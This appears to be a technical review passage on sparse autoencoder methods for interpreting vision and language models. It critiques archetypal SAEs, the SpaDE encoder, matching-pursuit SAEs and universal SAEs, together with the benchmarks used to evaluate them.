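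Coherence is the highest similarity, ignoring sign, between two atoms of the same dictionary. RA-SAE has the worst coherence of the SAEs. Its score of 0.973 means that at least two atoms are about 13 degrees apart, compared with 43 degrees for TopK. Atoms that close are nearly interchangeable, so we learn little about the patch from which one its code uses. The RA-SAE atoms also share a dominant direction, which accounts for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues regard such concentration as structure, but it could also be redundancy.

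Stable atoms might still have nothing to do with how the model classifies images. The plausibility benchmark compares them with the classifier's last layer, which has one weight vector v_i for each class. It finds the atom most similar to each v_i and averages the similarities over all c classes:

Plausibility = (1/c) Σ_i max_j v_i · D_j

| Model | Atoms | TopK | A-SAE | RA-SAE, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
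| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.1681 | 0.2172 | 0.1172 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.1684 | 0.3999 | 0.5581 |
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.2295 | 0.5920 | 0.6151 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.3125 | 0.6133 | 0.6213 |
| ViT | 512 | 0.1317 | 0.2079 | 0.1497 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.2939 | 0.3721 | 0.5014 |

The archetypal methods usually score much higher, but on ConvNeXt with 512 atoms, RA-SAE with δ = 1 scores below TopK and overtakes it only at 2,000 atoms. At 512 atoms, the unrelaxed A-SAE does better, so the library's default δ is a poor choice for a small dictionary on that model. Some of the archetypal methods' advantage may come from the centroids. A classifier's weights for a class often point towards the average activation of that class, and a K-means centroid is an average of similar activations. The paper does not score the centroids before training, which would show how much the SAE adds.

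The soft identifiability benchmark uses images whose contents are known in advance. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, each combining four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, such as different gems. They gave the SAE one atom per object and looked for the atom and threshold that best predicted whether each object was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 0.9447 for RA-SAE, 0.9482 for A-SAE and 0.8135 for TopK. If each collage shows 4 different objects out of 20, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time, so TopK's result is weaker than it looks and the archetypal methods' gain is substantial. However, a dictionary of 9 to 20 atoms is far from overcomplete, so the test provides little evidence of how well these methods separate thousands of concepts.

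### How much of the stability comes from the starting point

In the published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ starts at zero, so each atom begins as a single centroid. Two runs that share the same centroids begin with identical dictionaries and a stability of exactly 1, and they can diverge only through differences in their encoders and the order of the data. Two ordinary TopK SAEs begin with unrelated random dictionaries, so the paper's comparison changes both the constraint and the starting point.

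Fel and colleagues do not test the two separately. Their theoretical argument does not fill the gap either. For data sets A and A′ that differ by at most ε, they prove that

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k ε + 2√k min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

When the data are identical, ε is zero, but the second term remains and is so large that any two dictionaries of weighted averages satisfy the bound, however different they are.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) ran the missing comparison using the example notebook for archetypal SAEs, with DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits, and repeated it on Pythia 160M. The table shows stability, which is one minus the distance they reported.

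| SAE and starting dictionary | Stability, DINOv2 | R², DINOv2 | Stability, Pythia | R², Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.567 | 0.573 | 0.800 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, centroids | 0.757 | 0.542 | 0.830 | 0.758 |
| TopK, centroids | 0.932 | 0.570 | 0.888 | 0.914 |

An ordinary TopK SAE initialized from the centroids was more stable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed the activations better. In this setting, starting from the same centroids was enough to produce the stability, and the archetypal constraint reduced it.

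They also trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia from different random starts. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from an atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the constraint did not help independent runs learn similar atoms. The test may be somewhat harsh, since random weights over 4,096 centroids start each atom near the average of all the centroids, which is a poor starting point.

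Uncentred activations can also distort the stability score, because all centroids then share the mean as a common component and look alike. On DINOv2, the average similarity between different centroids was 0.298 before centring and about zero afterwards. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the activations, which includes subtracting the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the notebook or in Overcomplete. Fel and colleagues may still have centred the data for their main experiments, but users of the library should centre the activations before computing centroids and measuring stability.

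The evidence against the constraint comes from only one image class and one layer of a small language model, with no search over settings. The R² on DINOv2 was below 0.6, compared with 0.89 in the original study, so the full-scale result could differ. The critics also have a competing method. Their *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each atom to its encoder weights by fixing their inner product at one, and they report better agreement between seeds. Still, their objection to the original comparison does not depend on these experiments. A stability of 0.927 shows that runs with the same centroids end up with similar dictionaries, not that independent runs would discover the same concepts.

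A user can check this by running K-means twice with different seeds, passing each set of centroids to its own `RATopKSAE` and comparing the results with `cosine_hungarian_loss`. The baseline should be a TopK SAE that starts from the centroids. Another option is to train several SAEs and keep the atoms that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries this way on GPT-2. After brief further training, the dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary SAEs.

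### Archetypal concepts in DINOv2

The largest application of the method so far is *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used an archetypal SAE to study what DINOv2 has learned. Its dictionary of 32,000 atoms was trained on 1.4 million ImageNet images, with 128,000 centroids and eight active weights per token on average, and reached an R² above 88%. The description of the training doesn't name any software, so it is unclear whether Overcomplete was used, though the library offers the same combination of a BatchTopK encoder and an archetypal dictionary.

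The researchers calculated how much each concept contributed to the outputs of simple linear classifiers and predictors that run on DINOv2's activations. Different tasks relied on different concepts. The 50 most important concepts for finding the outlines of objects all responded to edges and boundaries. To study depth estimation, the researchers altered images to remove particular cues and found three groups of concepts, one responding to perspective lines, one to shadows and one to changes in texture.

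In classification, one of the three most important concepts for several classes was active almost everywhere except on the object. These "Elsewhere" concepts disappear when the researchers remove the object from the image, so they are not background detectors. A heatmap of one would suggest that the model recognises a rabbit by the grass around it, even though the signal depends on the rabbit.

Hundreds of other concepts were active only on register tokens, extra tokens that do not correspond to any patch. They responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. Three more concepts were active across the entire data set and encoded whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

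The study also found that the atoms formed clusters and were more alike than random directions. If a model packed in many concepts with as little interference as possible, their directions would be nearly perpendicular. It is hard to tell how much of this similarity comes from DINOv2, because the archetypal constraint produced a far more coherent dictionary than TopK in the earlier experiments on the same model. Comparing the atoms with the raw centroids, or with an ordinary SAE's atoms, would be more informative than comparing them with random directions.

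Some pairs of atoms pointed in almost opposite directions and represented contrasting things, such as white and black shirts. This exposes a flaw in the stability formula as Fel and colleagues wrote it. The formula allows the matching to flip an atom's sign, so a white-shirt atom in one run and a black-shirt atom in another would count as nearly the same concept.

From these patterns, *Into the Rabbit Hull* develops the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, which treats an activation as a sum of several weighted averages. A patch might combine one average over kinds of animal, another over colours and another over textures. This is plausible because of how transformers use attention heads, components that gather information from other tokens. Each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds up the heads' contributions. In one test, ten archetypes per image were enough to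 match the SAE's reconstruction. The researchers say such results are compatible with the hypothesis but don't prove it. If the hypothesis is right, a concept is a region around certain landmark points, and a dictionary of separate directions, archetypal or not, describes it only approximately.

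## Other studies: what encoders miss and what models share

The work on archetypal SAEs did not change the encoder, but the encoder also affects the results because it determines which activations each atom responds to. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked whether an SAE can miss some concepts because of its encoder.

### What an encoder can detect

Hindupur and colleagues show that for several common encoders, turning the atoms' scores, p = aW + b, into a code amounts to finding the point closest to p in a set S of allowed codes:

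z = the π in S that minimises ‖π − p‖²

For the vanilla encoder, S contains every vector without negative entries, so p = (3, −1, 2) becomes (3, 0, 2). For TopK with one weight, S contains only vectors with at most one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, so the same p becomes (3, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines two projections of this kind.

This step limits the shape of the region in which an atom is active. A vanilla or JumpReLU atom is active when its own score passes a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. It can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK atom is active when its score is among the K highest. If the scores have no bias b, making an activation longer multiplies them all equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. TopK can therefore separate concepts that lie in different directions, but not concepts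 that differ only in length. Overcomplete's linear encoder adds a bias to each score, so length can have some effect. TopK also uses a fixed number of weights, which limits it further when some concepts are more complex than others.

To avoid both limits, Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder. It gives each atom a prototype w_j, a point in the space of activations, and scores atoms by distance:

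z = sparsemax(−λ‖a − w_1‖², …, −λ‖a − w_k‖²)

Sparsemax returns the vector closest to its input whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 0.1, 0.3 and 2 between an activation and three prototypes, the code is (0.6, 0.4, 0). If the middle distance were 1.5, the code would be (1, 0, 0), so the number of non-zero weights depends on the activation. Each atom is active only in a limited region near its prototype. SpaDE reconstructs activations as weighted averages of atoms, whereas an archetypal SAE builds the atoms themselves by averaging activations with weights.

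### Tests of the encoders

The first test used six round clusters of points in a plane, 60 degrees apart, with centres alternately 1 and 3 units from the origin. The three outer centres form a triangle around the inner ones, so no straight line can separate an inner cluster from all the outer clusters. Hindupur and colleagues scored each atom by F1, which is 1 if the atom is active on every point in a cluster and no other points. Vanilla and JumpReLU SAEs had atoms that scored 1 for an outer cluster, but none scored above about 0.5 for an inner one. SpaDE had atoms that scored 1 for inner and outer clusters alike.

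TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, although all six lie in different directions. This may be partly because the TopK runs used at least four weights per point in a two-dimensional space. All four SAEs had similar reconstruction errors. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues therefore argue in a summary of the work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), that the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity are not enough to compare SAEs.

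The next test used five clusters that vary in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other encoders used more weights for clusters with more dimensions, and with one choice of settings SpaDE's count nearly matched the true dimensions. The study did not include BatchTopK, which also lets the number of weights vary and might avoid much of TopK's problem.

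Hindupur and colleagues then studied trained networks. In a small transformer trained on an artificial English-like grammar, some SpaDE atoms matched individual parts of speech perfectly, while vanilla and JumpReLU atoms matched them less well. For vision, they used DINOv2 activations from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 1,500 images per class. SpaDE had the best-matching atoms for every class, with perfect F1 scores for tench, English springer, French horn and gas pump. Its heatmaps also highlighted parts of objects, such as a dog's ears, eyes and paws.

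The vision test is a weak guide to how the encoders would behave in normal use of Overcomplete. Each SAE had only 200 atoms for activations of 768 numbers, so none of the dictionaries was overcomplete. The F1 score also uses an image's class as the concept, so a good atom gets a lower score if it detects something that several classes share, such as sky. Hindupur and colleagues studied only concepts that cannot occur together, whereas a patch can show fur and an ear at once. They present SpaDE as an example of designing an encoder around the data, not as the best SAE for every purpose.

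They do not name the software they used, and the Kempner Institute lists papers that Overcomplete contributed to without specifying which experiments relied on it. A user could try SpaDE by supplying it through the library's `encoder_module` setting.

### Matching pursuit

SpaDE still computes its code in one pass. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, instead built an SAE around matching pursuit, an algorithm from the 1990s that adds one atom at a time. The algorithm keeps a residual, the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. At each step it picks the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest, uses that inner product as the atom's weight, and subtracts the weighted atom from the residual.

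Take the earlier example's atoms for fur (1, 0), whiskers (0, 1) and a cat's face (0.6, 0.8), now with the activation (1, 2):

| Step | Residual | Fur | Whiskers | Face | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 2.2 | add face with weight 2.2 |
| 2 | (−0.32, 0.24) | −0.32 | 0.24 | 0 | add whiskers with weight 0.24 |

The code is (0, 0.24, 2.2), and the reconstruction is (1.32, 2). Each step lowers the squared length of the residual by the square of the new weight, so an extra step can never make the reconstruction worse. Here the squared length falls from 5 to 0.16 and then to 0.1024.

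A TopK encoder that used the scores from step 1 and kept the two highest would give whiskers a weight of 2 and the face a weight of 2.2, and rebuild the activation as (1.32, 3.76). The second number is nearly twice what it should be because the face atom already contains much of the whiskers direction. A real TopK SAE can learn encoder weights that differ from its atoms, but one fixed set of weights cannot correct for every combination of overlapping atoms. Costa and colleagues argue that one-pass encoders therefore favour dictionaries whose atoms are nearly perpendicular, even when the underlying concepts are similar.

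Matching pursuit also has a weakness, because it never revises a choice. One unit of fur and two of whiskers would rebuild (1, 2) exactly, but the algorithm misses this code because it first picks the face, which scores highest at the start. It then gets stuck, since no atom has a positive inner product with the residual, (−0.32, 0). Costa and colleagues cite a theorem that the reconstruction eventually becomes as good as the dictionary allows, but it covers the classical algorithm, which ignores signs when comparing inner products. Their published procedure takes the largest signed value.

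### What matching pursuit found

Costa and colleagues first trained their matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. With 1,000 atoms, it rebuilt the images better than vanilla, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level they tried. With ten weights per image, it kept improving as they added atoms, while the others levelled off.

Its most frequently used atoms looked like pen strokes. The atoms with the largest average weights looked like whole digits, and the algorithm tended to add them first. Costa and colleagues see this as a hint of hierarchy, in which a rough digit comes first and details follow. But the method itself partly causes this order, because each step picks the atom that removes the most error.

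The MP-SAE's dictionary was also more redundant than the others, as measured by the Babel function. This function adds up each atom's similarities to its r closest neighbours and takes the highest total in the dictionary. But the atoms that the MP-SAE used together for one image were less alike than those the other SAEs combined, because once the algorithm has subtracted an atom, a near-copy can account for little of what remains.

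A longer companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested hierarchy directly with 20 artificial concepts. Three of the eleven parent concepts had three children each, and a child could be active only when its parent was. Ordinary SAEs tend to show feature absorption on such data, in which a child's atom takes over part of its parent's direction. For example, if a "spaniel" atom also contains "dog", the "dog" atom is too weak on pictures of spaniels.

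Vanilla and BatchTopK SAEs showed this absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each nested part of the dictionary to rebuild the data on its own, sometimes avoided it but distorted the relations between siblings. The MP-SAE recovered the true atoms when concepts at the same level had similarities of 0 or 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered them only partly, and at 0.9 it kept the levels apart but lost the similarities within them.

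The test suited matching pursuit because parents and children were exactly perpendicular in the artificial data. The MP-SAE could also continue until the residual was small, whereas the other SAEs were held to an average of 1.36 weights.

The MP-SAE had a higher R² than vanilla, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at comparable sparsity on activations from SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and ViT. The researchers trained one SAE per setting, so it's unclear how much the results would vary between runs. The MP-SAE also lets users choose the number of weights after training. Adding steps kept improving the MP-SAE's reconstructions, while TopK SAEs often got worse when they used more weights than in training.

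*From Flat to Hierarchical* also studied models that place images and captions in the same space. Most atoms in the ordinary SAEs responded almost entirely to either images or text, while many MP-SAE atoms responded to both. This result is based on a score for each atom, its average weight on images divided by the sum of its average weights on images and text. An atom that responded to zebras in pictures and buses in captions could still score a balanced 0.5, so the score alone does not show that an atom responds to the same concept in both.

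### Using MpSAE and its cost

Overcomplete's version is `MpSAE`, documented on the Kempner Institute's *Matching Pursuit SAE (MpSAE)* page. Users should set the number of steps, `k`, because the default of 1 gives each activation a single atom. An optional `dropout` setting hides random atoms at each step during training. `encode` returns the residual instead of the pre-codes, so a loss function that uses pre-codes needs rewriting.

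The page strongly recommends an extra loss term against dead codes. The term applies to atoms whose largest weight in the batch is below 0.01. If there are more than ten, it averages their inner products with the residuals and subtracts a hundredth of that average from the loss. Training then moves these atoms towards what the dictionary has failed to reconstruct. Because the term averages over the whole batch, it pulls them all towards the average residual. This could revive them as near-copies of each other, and the term has little effect if the average residual is near zero.

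Each MP-SAE step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, which takes about as much computation as a complete encoding in an ordinary SAE. Finding ten weights therefore takes about as much computation as ten encodings, and the steps must run one after another. In a replication on the language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 atoms and 300 million tokens, an ordinary SAE trained in about two hours on one H100 GPU. An MP-SAE that stopped when the residual was small took about a day, even with a cap on the number of steps. The version with a fixed number of steps, which Overcomplete uses, trained more than three times faster than that MP-SAE and reconstructed activations slightly better.

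The replication also found that better reconstruction did not make the atoms more useful. The MP-SAEs explained more variance than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but did worse at sparse probing, which tests how well a few atoms predict known properties of a text. They also showed more feature absorption than the ordinary SAEs, the opposite of the result on artificial data, possibly because absorption saves weights, so an encoder that is better at reducing error may absorb more features. No MP-SAE had dead atoms, even without the extra loss. These results come from a few SAEs on one layer of one language model, and a similar test on a vision model would be more relevant to Overcomplete's users. Until someone runs one, it makes sense to start with BatchTopK because it takes less compute.

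### One code for several models

The studies so far analyse one model at a time. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) asked whether different vision models share concepts. Their universal SAE gives each model its own encoder and dictionary but numbers the atoms the same way across models. If atom 12 represents curves, for example, each dictionary has its own direction for curves, and every encoder should give atom 12 a large weight when the image shows a curve.

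Each training step picks one model i at random, encodes its activations, and uses the code to rebuild the activations of every model j:

loss = Σ_j ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z⁽ⁱ⁾D⁽ʲ⁾‖

The step then updates only model i's encoder and dictionary. Each encoder therefore has to produce codes that also work with the other models' dictionaries. Each row must correspond to the same part of the same image in every model, so the researchers resized DINOv2's token grid to match the others.

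In one study, researchers trained a universal SAE with 6,144 atoms on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and an ImageNet-trained ViT, using ImageNet images. R² was 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT, compared with about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 for separate SAEs. Codes from one model also reconstructed part of the variance in each of the others. The encoder's linear layer, batch normalisation and ReLU match one of the two designs in Overcomplete's documentation, but the library's name does not appear in the description of the training.

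To find out which concepts the models share, Thasarathan and colleagues counted how often each atom was active in each model. If p_i is model i's share of an atom's activity and M is the number of models, the firing entropy is

FE = −(1 / log M) Σ_i p_i log p_i

An atom scores 1 if it is equally active in all three models, 0.63 if it is equally active in two, and 0 if it is active in only one. The scores peaked at 1 and around 0.6, with more than 1,000 atoms at the upper peak and few below 0.2.

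An atom that is active on 100 patches in each model scores 1 even if the patches differ between models. The researchers therefore also measured co-firing, the share of an atom's active patches on which it is active in all three models. This share was between 50 and 80% for roughly the 100 most important atoms, but the average was 27% for DINOv2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

Atoms that co-fired more often also contributed more to the reconstructions. The correlation was 0.63 overall and 0.89 among atoms with at least 1,000 co-fires. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. But atoms that are active more often tend to have more co-fires and a larger average weight, so the correlation partly reflects how common each concept is.

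The atoms active in only one model are consistent with how that model was trained. Those specific to DINOv2 responded to converging perspective lines, tilted views and the top faces of boxes. DINOv2's training compares different crops of an image, which may encourage the model to represent geometry. SigLIP was trained on images paired with text, and one of its atoms responded both to star shapes and to the printed word "star".

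Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal dictionaries with those of separately trained SAEs. Only 38% of ViT's atoms, 26% of DINOv2's and 23% of SigLIP's had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. They take this to suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. However, the work on archetypal SAEs showed that two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model also disagree about many atoms. Without a comparison between two such SAEs as a baseline, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from joint training.

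### Shared concepts or correlated activations

The training rewards an encoder for predicting the other models' activations, which it can do from correlations alone. Suppose one model detects cows, another detects grass, and most cows in the training images stand on grass. A single atom could then represent cows in the first model and grass in the second, with positive R² between the models and frequent co-firing.

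Thasarathan and colleagues generated artificial images that make the same atom as active as possible in each model. For curves, crosses and keypads, the images looked alike across models, although DINOv2's simpler patterns were larger. For an atom they had labelled "brown grass" from its heatmaps, the images for some models contained birds, which suggests that what activates this shared atom differs from model to model.

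The ImageNet-trained SAE also worked fairly well on close-ups of textures and photographs of celebrities, although R² fell to between 0.45 and 0.75. The patterns of co-firing were similar, which makes it less likely that the shared atoms depend entirely on coincidences in ImageNet. A more direct test would use images that separate things that usually occur together, such as cows on a beach, and check whether an atom still fires for the cow in every model. Changing the atom's weight in each model and comparing the effects on their outputs would then show whether the models also use the concept in the same way.
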